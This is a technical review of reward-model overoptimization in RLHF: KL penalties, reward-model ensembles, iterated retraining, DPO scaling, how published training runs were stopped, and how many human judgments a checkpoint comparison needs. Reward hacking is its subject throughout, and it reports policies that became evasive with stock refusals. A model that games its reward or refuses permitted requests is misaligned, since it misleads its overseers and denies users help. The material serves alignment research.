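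They also tested only penalties that pull the policy toward the original starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares these with a method that periodically resets the reference model to the current policy. As a control, its experiments kept the original reference and divided the penalty's strength, β, by the round number. Both methods would end at the same policy if every round converged. The declining penalty did notably better than a fixed one, but resetting the reference did better still, probably because resets keep the policy near the good answers it found in the previous round. A penalty's design can therefore affect quality, even if its strength only slows the policy's movement away from the starting model.

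*Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that KL regularization does not solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose the starting model writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.1 nats. A KL penalty or threshold would do little to prevent this, but people who read a few hundred answers would probably come across the overrated answer.

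### Reward-model size, training data and policy size

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies allow more optimization. In their reinforcement-learning runs, which kept the policy size and the 90,000 comparisons fixed, they could use the same α for every proxy, while β fell smoothly and roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. They plotted the coefficients but did not publish a table of peak divergences. Since α stays the same while β falls, both the ideal distance and the gain at the peak must increase with proxy size.

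More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. New comparisons reduced the loss far more than repeated training on old ones. Averaged across sizes, proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

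Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* takes up this question with a theoretical model in which the best achievable gain is proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. It implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 11%. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting model's answers, so the 2.3 nats should not be applied to PPO, which uses KL much less efficiently.

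Policy size mattered less in the original experiment. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) suggests that this result may not carry over to other training objectives. It describes runs on Pythia, a family of open language models, with an objective that does not tie the policy to its starting model. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at KL values that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached without immediate collapse. A developer who found a safe KL budget on a small model could not have relied on it for a larger one.

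### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different errors, it will be harder for a policy to exploit them all at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. They trained the five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

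They combined the five scores in three ways. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score, so an answer does well only if it scores highly on every proxy. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalizes answers whose scores differ across proxies.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

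PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notable loss of quality. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which left the policy with a much lower final gold score. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a strong one can halt the policy well before its gold score peaks.

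In a longer test of 10,000 PPO steps, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level, and Coste and colleagues concluded that their method removes the need for early stopping. This is the most direct challenge to the case for choosing checkpoints carefully, but the noise in their experiment was unusually easy to remove because they reversed labels at random, so the errors had no consistent direction. Five proxies can still share a systematic bias from their labels, as Anthropic's two reward models could. In that case, even the lowest of the five scores is too high, and the variance between them doesn't reveal the error.

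The experiment also suggests that a developer can't tell from validation loss alone which reward model will withstand a long run. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. But among the proxies that Coste and colleagues trained, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

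### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Anthropic's weekly retraining is an example of iterated RLHF, in which optimization alternates with retraining. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each round follows the original curve, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the score, moves the peak to k times the original distance, and multiplies the peak gain by k. With four rounds, the peak would occur at 16 times the original KL and give four times the gain. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds became too short.

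A later simulation found a smaller benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

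Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. It did better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample of constant size, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the advantage may reflect how little data the experiment began with. Each round added preferences for 1,000 prompts, below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues observed, although with different models.

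The starting point for each round also mattered. Returning to the original starting model was the most reliable, since it discarded any faults from the previous round. When the team continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the weights of the latest policy with those of its own starting point produced steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

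The formula assumes that each round covers only part of the distance, so these results don't directly refute it. Wolf and colleagues trained for a full 6,000 PPO steps in every round, which could take a policy past its peak each time. They recommend early stopping for developers who carry a policy from one round into the next. Developers who retrain still need to choose a checkpoint, and a bad choice in one round can harm the next.

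### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for a converged RLHF policy and solves it for the reward, which gives β log[π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the usual reward-model loss, where the constant cancels. The policy learns to make preferred answers more probable, relative to the starting model, than rejected ones.

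In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how quality changes with KL under these algorithms. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

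For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. In many runs it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A length penalty changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent the fall.

One cause is that the loss constrains only the answers in the comparisons. Suppose labelers compared the same two answers to a prompt twice, preferring the first answer once and the second answer once. The loss is lowest when the policy treats the two alike. The policy could do this by giving each a probability of 50%, but also by moving nearly all of its probability to a third answer that no labeler saw.

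Rafailov and colleagues also found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula described the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. If the best-of-n formula is the right one, missing the peak loses more of the gain, and the five checkpoints at successive doublings of training steps would guarantee only 89% of the peak gain, compared with 94% under the reinforcement-learning formula.

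In these experiments, after controlling for model size, there was little or no relation between a model's win rate and either its accuracy at predicting preferences or its training loss. Developers who use direct methods therefore need an outside evaluation for the same reason as those who use PPO. They should also save checkpoints early in the first pass through the data, since the best one may come before the first scheduled evaluation.

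### The absence of human judges

Most of these experiments used a gold reward model to judge the answers, and Rafailov's used GPT-4. None used human judges. The gold score can fall short of human judgment even when it works as intended. Gao and colleagues printed a series of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it selected a definition of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

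Coste and colleagues printed several policies' answers to a request for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained against a single proxy wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The two cautious ensemble methods led to less repetitive answers, which the team presented as strong results. But one answer placed Seattle-Tacoma International Airport 43 miles away, and the other placed it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 20 miles from downtown, so a human judge who checked the distance would have rejected both.

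Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that the gold and proxy models may share errors. Shared errors would make the gold score too high for a heavily optimized policy, so human preference would probably peak earlier than the gold score does. They also warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

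Even 100 nats of KL in one paper may not equal 100 nats in another. Coste and colleagues estimated KL for PPO as half the average squared difference in log-probability, while the usual estimate averages the difference itself. The two agree for small changes but can diverge widely for large ones. OpenAI's summarization researchers found a similar rise and fall in quality with human judges, but they tested only a few policies on one task, so their results can't locate the peak for a different model. A developer can use these simulations to decide how to space checkpoints, but needs new human comparisons to find the peak.

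## How published training runs were stopped

Published accounts rarely support the common claim that AI developers stop their RLHF runs based on human evaluation. In most accounts, developers used a reward-model score, a set of benchmarks or a length fixed in advance to decide when to stop, and people judged a few candidates before or afterward. The accounts vary in completeness, and one of the most complete dates from 2021.

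### A KL budget in WebGPT

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The models sent text commands to a simple browser, collected quotations and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. The researchers trained the starting models on about 6,000 human demonstrations and the reward models on about 16,000 comparisons of answers. They then used PPO to train each policy to raise the reward-model score, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02.

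The team used the reward-model score to decide when to stop supervised training, and this score usually kept improving after the validation loss had reached its minimum. For the reward models, they used accuracy on validation comparisons, which led to a single pass through the data at every model size. For reinforcement learning, they limited how far the policy could diverge from the starting model (a KL budget) and used the reward-model score to choose the number of PPO iterations within that limit.

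The score can't determine how large that budget should be, because it usually keeps rising as the policy moves away from the starting model. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the team had people compare the results of a couple of budgets. They didn't run this comparison for the two smaller models, but chose budgets guided by the large model's result.

| Model size (parameters) | Supervised passes | PPO iterations | KL divergence per episode |
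|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 2 | 19 | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 5 | 30 | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 3 | 18 | about 12 nats |

Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations sparingly because they were noisy and expensive. To compare two answers, a labeler had to check their claims against the references, which took about ten minutes. At that rate, 200 comparisons between two budgets would take about 33 hours. The team tuned other training settings in much the same way and put less effort into the smaller models.

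They evidently didn't copy the largest model's budget to the smaller ones. The 13-billion-parameter policy trained for 12 more iterations than the largest but stopped at little more than half the largest model's divergence. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest model had a larger budget than the middle one. The figures are hard to apply to other tasks because an episode covers everything the policy writes for one question, which can include dozens of browser commands as well as the answer. A divergence of 12 nats over all that text is a much smaller change per token than the same divergence over a 48-token summary.

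The team had only 18 possible stopping points in the largest model's run, because each PPO iteration covered 65,536 commands and answers and took several hours. The large batches also made the KL divergence grow slowly at first, so the strength of the KL penalty mattered less until the run approached convergence. To some extent, the team could therefore stop early instead of tuning the penalty. Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, two of the WebGPT researchers, later found in a simulation with Leo Gao that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping.

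That simulation also shows a weakness in the WebGPT rule. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence removes one source of error, but in the simulation a higher proxy score at the same divergence did not mean better answers. Suppose a developer tries two learning rates and both policies reach 12 nats, one with an average score of 1.1 and the other with 1.3. The reward model predicts that people will prefer the second policy's answers 55% of the time, but those answers may be no better.

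Human comparisons also led the team to leave reinforcement learning out of the models it presented as its main results. Labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter policy trained with reinforcement learning to the starting model's answers 58% of the time. When the starting model instead wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, labelers preferred that answer to a single answer from the starting model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

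Best-of-64 sampling has a divergence of 3.2 nats, about a quarter of the trained policy's. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the advantage of best-of-64 sampling. One is that the reward model was trained mostly on data from supervised models and best-of-n sampling, which may have made the reward model easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

The team also had a cheaper alternative to human evaluation, a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling, but they limited this claim to models that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so they could not have used it to choose the KL budget. Some of their human judgments were also not strictly held out, because they added many comparisons collected for evaluation and tuning to the reward model's training data.

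### Fixed run lengths in OpenAI's summarization models and InstructGPT

In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues stopped training both final policies at a planned length of 1 million summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 18 nats and the larger one at 14.

Because the training length was fixed, β largely determined how far the policy would drift. It therefore acted like a stopping rule, although the team chose it before training began. Labelers' earlier judgments of policies trained with different penalties could have guided that choice, but the team did not say it based the final setting on them.

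The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell linearly during these runs. Halfway through a linear decay to zero, the rate is still half its initial value, and the policy has not yet had the small updates that come at the end. If judges prefer the final checkpoint to the halfway one, those smaller updates may be the reason, rather than the extra training. If they prefer the halfway checkpoint, a shorter run with its own full decay might do better still. Testing either possibility would have taken a lot of compute, since training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

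The team set aside 1,913 posts for model selection but didn't specify whether people or the reward model judged the candidates on them. Human judgments did help select the reward model, and so helped determine what the policy would optimize. Labelers had recorded how confident they were in each choice, and the team worked out the confidence level above which each labeler could be expected to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. The team then selected reward models using only validation labels above that level.

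OpenAI applied a similar approach to a much wider range of requests in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Each policy trained on 256,000 answers over about 500 PPO iterations, with β at 0.02. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so each policy answered each prompt about eight times. Using the same settings makes the three sizes easier to compare, but there is no reason to expect one training length to be best for all of them.

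The team kept a moving average of the policy's weights with a decay rate of 0.992, so roughly the last 125 updates contributed most of the average. This smooths out some of the random variation in quality between late checkpoints. It does little against overoptimization, because if the policy peaked long before the end of training, the average consists almost entirely of weights from after the peak.

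Ouyang and colleagues selected final InstructGPT models by reward-model score on validation prompts, but they applied this rule to the supervised baselines, not to reinforcement learning. They trained those baselines for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Validation loss indicated overfitting after the first pass, yet further training improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. The team found that the score predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

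The InstructGPT team also used reward-model score to choose checkpoints of two comparison models, which it had trained on public collections of language tasks. In a separate contest, two researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make the original GPT-3 follow instructions. The winning text was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

The reward-model score was easier to trust for choosing among supervised checkpoints because those models had not been trained to raise it. Picking the best of a few such models exploits the reward model's errors far less than hundreds of rounds of PPO do. Its success there is therefore weak evidence that the score is reliable for choosing among RLHF checkpoints.

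InstructGPT's main reported results came from human evaluation. Labelers compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Labelers had put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because it cared most about those. Such an evaluation could reveal that a policy had become more helpful but less accurate, a change that a reward model trained on the earlier labels might score highly.

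In early experiments, RLHF lowered the policy's scores on public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. Labelers' preferences hardly changed, which suggests that they had not noticed the losses. If the team had chosen among these policies by human preference alone, it could have kept one that had lost abilities it wanted to preserve.

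### Human ratings along Anthropic's runs

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, comes closer to providing the evidence that a human stopping rule would require. The team replaced human judgments about harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared answers according to a short list of written principles. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. For comparison, the team trained one ordinary RLHF model on human judgments of helpfulness alone and another on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

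Crowdworkers compared replies in conversation, as in Anthropic's earlier study. The team collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 checkpoints from various runs and model sizes. Each comparison involved two checkpoints, so each checkpoint averaged about 860 helpfulness and 680 harmlessness comparisons. The team turned the choices into Elo scores and plotted them against the amount of training.

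The policies generally became more helpful as training continued, but late in both ordinary RLHF runs their harmlessness scores fell. The score of the policy trained only on helpfulness probably fell because it became more willing to assist with dangerous requests. The other policy's decline is more surprising because its reward model was also trained on harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected that this policy had become increasingly evasive and met sensitive questions with stock refusals.

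Evasion could raise the reward but lower the human rating because crowdworkers received different instructions for each. When Anthropic collected the comparisons for the reward model, it asked only for the more harmless reply, which probably produced many labels in favor of evasion. For the new evaluation, it told crowdworkers to choose the more thoughtful and open reply when two were similarly harmless. Reusing the old instructions would probably have hidden the decline, even with fresh judgments on new conversations.

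An automatic measure gave the opposite result. The team fine-tuned a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, then applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 held-out prompts. The predicted harmfulness of the policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell as training continued. The two results are compatible, because a refusal can be completely harmless and still be worse than a careful answer. A developer who relied on the automatic measure would have kept a late checkpoint, while one who relied on the crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings would have kept an earlier one. A late checkpoint might still be the better choice if helpfulness mattered most, so developers must decide how much each quality counts before they can use human ratings to choose a checkpoint.

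Some policies trained with the written principles also became too harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, and others added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The team responded by changing the training signal, rewriting principles to discourage overreaction and using 16 different principles to label comparisons.

The team also limited the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the labeling model gave nearly all the probability to one of the two answers when it reasoned step by step. This made the trained policies' responses less extreme. The team judged many of these improvements by reading outputs, without a formal comparison. Early stopping would have limited the same faults but would also have given up whatever the later training improved.

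Bai and colleagues used the ratings to compare training methods and did not report using them to choose which checkpoint to keep. The project shows that a developer could collect enough human judgments to follow several runs, but not that Anthropic used those judgments to decide when to stop.

### Automatic selection and human checks in Llama 2-Chat

Meta combined automatic and human selection more explicitly in developing Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models released in 2023. It trained five successive RLHF versions and improved its reward models as new human comparisons arrived each week. For the early versions, it sampled several answers to each prompt from the largest model and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. It later added PPO.

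The PPO runs lasted between 200 and 400 iterations of 512 answers each. The developers decided when to stop using evaluations on held-out prompts, which may not have involved human judges, since a reward model or another program can also score the answers. At about 330 seconds per iteration, a full run of the 70-billion-parameter model took between 18 and 37 hours. People would have had to return their judgments within hours to influence a run in progress, although they could have compared saved checkpoints later.

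The developers also trained several candidates for each version in different ways. To save money and time, they first compared the candidates by their scores from the latest reward models, and later had people evaluate the major versions. They had already checked that the reward models' scores broadly matched the ratings that three annotators gave to answers on a seven-point scale.

They took two precautions against trusting the score too far. First, they also scored the candidates with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public comparisons, and looked for disagreement. They found none and thought the regular updates might have helped. The two reward models could still share a bias, but their different training data made this check more independent than Anthropic's, which split a single dataset. Second, they included answers from both the new and the previous version in the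 next round of human labeling, which let them compare the two directly without extra labeling.

Even so, the score did not reveal that the third version, though better overall, was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poetry. The developers discovered this by examining its outputs. They had trained it only on answers sampled from the second version. For later versions, they also included the best answers from earlier ones, and the problem eased. An average over many kinds of prompts can hide the loss of one skill, whether people or a reward model do the judging, so it helps to read the outputs as well as measure the win rate.

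The model also did less well in the final human evaluation than in the automatic ones. The developers' own reward models scored the latest version above ChatGPT. Its advantage was smaller when judged by GPT-4, which the developers considered more neutral, but its win rate was still above 60%. On about 4,000 prompts, human judges preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties, which gives a win rate of about 52% if each tie counts as half a win. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap.

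### Step limits and benchmarks in newer models

Many newer models train partly on problems whose answers a program can check, so learned reward models may supply only part of the training signal. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The final reinforcement-learning stage of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards from learned reward models only in the last 400. DeepSeek reported that longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. In one experiment, the reward rose while the policy's performance on competitive programming problems fell.

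This limit works like a KL budget measured in steps. It let DeepSeek train the policy for much longer on checkable problems than on the less reliable reward. However, part of the evidence for the limit came from an automatic programming benchmark, which can't measure whether people have begun to find the answers long-winded or insincere. Rufus-Air's developers placed RLHF last for a similar reason.

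Openly documented models best show how developers choose checkpoints today. For Tülu 3, a training recipe published in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI chose checkpoints by their scores on a development set of benchmarks and held out other benchmarks for a final test. This protects the reported results from selection bias, as fresh human judgments would. But the final reinforcement-learning stage used checkable rewards, so the rule is of limited use for deciding when to stop a run that optimizes a learned reward model.

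Developers still have a lot of discretion when benchmarks disagree. For Olmo 3, which the same institute released in 2025, the developers put reasoning ahead of chat scores. In doing so, they decided what the model was for, which is different from having judges read answers and choose the ones they prefer.

When developers involve people in evaluation today, they often do so at the release stage. *CharacterFlywheel* describes social chat models that were tested on live users at this stage. OpenAI had both user data and testers' impressions before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. Such tests compare a finished candidate with the model already in use. They can prevent a bad release, but if the candidate fails, they don't show which earlier checkpoint would have been better.

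Developers of closed models usually disclose less about their training runs. The system cards they publish with new models mainly report results of tests, such as safety tests, on the released version and sometimes on earlier checkpoints. In these cards, developers seldom say why training ended when it did or how many other checkpoints they considered.

### How much human evaluation decided

Four of the projects published enough detail to compare the length of their PPO runs.

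| Model | Length of training | KL penalty β | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization models | 1 million summaries | 0.05 | Planned length |
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | about 1.2 million commands and answers | 0.02 | KL budget, informed by human comparisons |
| InstructGPT | 256,000 answers | 0.02 | Planned length |
| Llama 2-Chat | about 100,000–200,000 answers | 0.005–0.01 | Evaluations on held-out prompts, judge unspecified |

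WebGPT is the only one of these projects for which published evidence shows that human comparisons influenced when training stopped, and they did so directly for only one of its three model sizes. Researchers at the other projects may also have looked at intermediate checkpoints, since researchers routinely read samples from their models and may not report an informal check that changed a setting. But the publications don't establish that developers generally use human evaluation to decide when to stop.

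Published runs commonly use a mixed rule, in which automatic scores eliminate most candidates and people decide a few of the remaining choices. Automatic scoring comes first because it can handle many more candidates than people can. A team that tried five learning rates and four penalties and saved ten checkpoints from each run would have 200 candidates, far too many for people to compare with any precision, but a reward model could score them all overnight.

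The mixed rule works only if a good checkpoint survives the automatic stage. Suppose people would prefer the checkpoint at 10 nats, but the reward-model score keeps rising up to 40 nats. If the team sends human judges the three highest-scoring checkpoints, all three may lie between 30 and 40 nats. The judges will choose the best of these, and the team will have no sign that a better one existed. WebGPT avoided this by having people compare different KL budgets and using the reward-model score only within a budget. Other developers can do much the same by having people compare the highest-scoring checkpoints at several distances from the starting model.

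## Comparing checkpoints with human judges: procedure, sample size and cost

Comparing checkpoints from several distances is mostly ordinary survey practice. The developer hides which model wrote which answer, collects enough judgments to tell the checkpoints apart, and allows for luck in the highest score. The steps below come from several projects, and none of the runs described so far used all of them.

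### The procedure

1. Save checkpoints at increasing KL divergences, for example at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 nats. Such coarse spacing is enough because quality changes slowly near its peak.
2. Read about 50 answers from each checkpoint and drop any checkpoint that is plainly broken, such as one that repeats itself endlessly. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a reader of 50 has a 92% chance of meeting it. Don't use the reward-model score for this step.
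3. Choose prompts that played no part in training or in earlier decisions, and have every checkpoint answer the same ones.
4. Pair each answer with one from a fixed opponent, the baseline. Hide which model wrote which answer, randomize their order, and mix all the checkpoints into one batch so that every labeler judges all of them.
5. Calculate each checkpoint's win rate against the baseline, or fit Elo scores, and plot the results against KL divergence. Do this with and without an adjustment for length.
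6. Choose the checkpoint with the best result. If two are too close to separate, have labelers compare them directly or keep the one nearer the starting model, since overshooting the peak costs more than undershooting it.
7. Collect new judgments of the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts, and use only these to report its quality.

The sampling settings in step 3 should match those that users will get. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0 for their final evaluations because that gave better summaries, while Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to choose 0.8 for WebGPT. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so changing the temperature may affect early checkpoints more than late ones.

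The baseline in step 4 should be about as good as the checkpoints. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a checkpoint's Elo score is about 17 points if it wins 50% of them and about 29 points if it wins 90%. In the second case, the developer would need almost three times as many judgments to get the same precision as in the first. The starting model may therefore be a poor baseline for late checkpoints that beat it easily. A middle checkpoint or the model already in use would often be better.

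A common baseline works well for surveying the whole range, because eight checkpoints need only eight sets of comparisons instead of the 28 needed to pair them all with each other. But it is inefficient for separating two finalists. If one wins 50% against the baseline and the other 55%, detecting that difference takes about 3,100 judgments in all, while a direct comparison takes about 780. The baseline design needs more judgments because it subtracts one estimated win rate from another, and the result includes the uncertainty in both.

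Hiding the models' names may not be enough to blind the judges. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they removed WebGPT's citations, which would have identified it, and hired new contractors who hadn't seen the project's detailed instructions. They still thought the comparison was less blind than one with answers written by people using the same browser, because the styles differed. Checkpoints from one run share a format, which helps, but a labeler who has read fifty answers from a late checkpoint may well recognize its stock phrases.

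Labelers also need a reason to read carefully. In OpenAI's summarization project, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. For WebGPT, labelers rated how trustworthy an answer's sources were, marked how well those sources supported each claim, and then gave an overall preference. Nakano and colleagues required the whole procedure for only a tenth of the comparisons and made most of the intermediate steps optional for the rest.

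### How many judgments a comparison takes

The number of judgments depends on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. If judges truly prefer a checkpoint to its opponent with probability p, the number of comparisons needed to distinguish its win rate from 50% is approximately

n = [ z₁ × 0.5 + z₂ × √(p(1 − p)) ]² / (p − 0.5)²

The value z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which would declare a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

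| True win rate | Elo gap | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power | Judgments to pick the better model 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 62 | 15 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 259 | 65 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 | 1,047 | 268 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,904 | 6,563 | 1,689 |

At 80% power, the number of judgments needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the margin over 50%. A margin of 0.05 needs about 800 judgments, and halving the margin roughly quadruples that number.

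The last column applies when a developer only has to choose which of two checkpoints to keep, not prove that they differ. Keeping whichever wins more comparisons identifies the better one 95% of the time with about a third of the judgments needed to show a difference. Even 100 judgments would identify it 84% of the time when the true win rate is 55%. If the true win rate is 52%, choosing the wrong checkpoint does little harm, so few developers would want to pay for 4,900 judgments to avoid it. The stricter counts matter when a developer wants to claim that a later checkpoint is worse, for instance to justify ending an expensive run.

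In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined winning margins in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the winner took no more than 60% of those votes. The models came from many developers and differed widely in quality, so the margins between neighboring checkpoints of one run are probably smaller. Lee concludes that an inconclusive human evaluation often means the developer collected too few judgments, and shouldn't be taken as evidence that the models are equally good.

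Lee recommends setting the budget from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies that about 731 judgments are needed for 90% power. But the standard error of a win rate from 50 comparisons is 7 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 50%, in which case no budget would be large enough, or 63%, in which case about 150 judgments would do. Deciding in advance what difference would be worth acting on is a safer way to set the budget. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and measuring how long each judgment takes.

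If a share t of comparisons end in ties, the developer needs about 1/(1 − t) times as many comparisons as it would without ties. At the 31.5% tie rate in Llama 2-Chat's comparison with ChatGPT, 783 decisive judgments would take about 1,140 comparisons. Lee discards ties, while Nakano and colleagues counted each as half a win. The two methods need almost the same number of comparisons, because half-wins shrink the margin but also reduce the random variation.

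### Disagreement among labelers

The formula makes no allowance for labeler error. That is correct if the developer wants to know which checkpoint a typical labeler prefers, because disagreement between labelers is then a difference in taste, which the win rate already includes. But developers often care about a more considered judgment, and each label is only a noisy measure of it. The errors then pull the observed win rate toward 50%, which raises the number of labels required.

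Stiennon and colleagues measured how much noise there was. On training comparisons that several people had labeled, a single label agreed with the researchers' own choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels agreed 77% of the time. Suppose that the researchers' choice is always correct, and that labelers err independently and equally often in either direction. If a checkpoint truly gives the better answer in 55% of pairs, single labels will favor it in

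0.72 × 0.55 + 0.28 × 0.45 = 52.2%

of them. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 4,050 labels, more than five times the 783 needed without errors. With majorities of three, the observed rate is 52.7%, which takes about 2,690 comparisons. Each of these has three labels, so the total is about 8,070.

Single labels on new comparisons are therefore the better use of money, which supports the team's decision to collect only one label for most pairs. This result doesn't depend on the exact agreement rates. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three can increase the observed margin by at most half, which reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of at most 2.25 but triples the number of labels per comparison. Repeated labels make more sense when prompts are scarce, since majorities of three need only two thirds as many comparisons in this example.

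The 72% figure probably makes the labelers look less accurate than they were, because the researchers were not reliable either. On a set of comparisons that many of them had labeled, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. In the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every disagreement is a random error, and each labeler is right with probability a, two labelers agree with probability

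a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 72% then implies that each labeler is right about 83% of the time. Detecting a true 55% win rate now takes about 1,780 labels with one label per comparison, or about 3,260 with three. Single labeling is still more efficient, but noise adds less than half as many labels as before.

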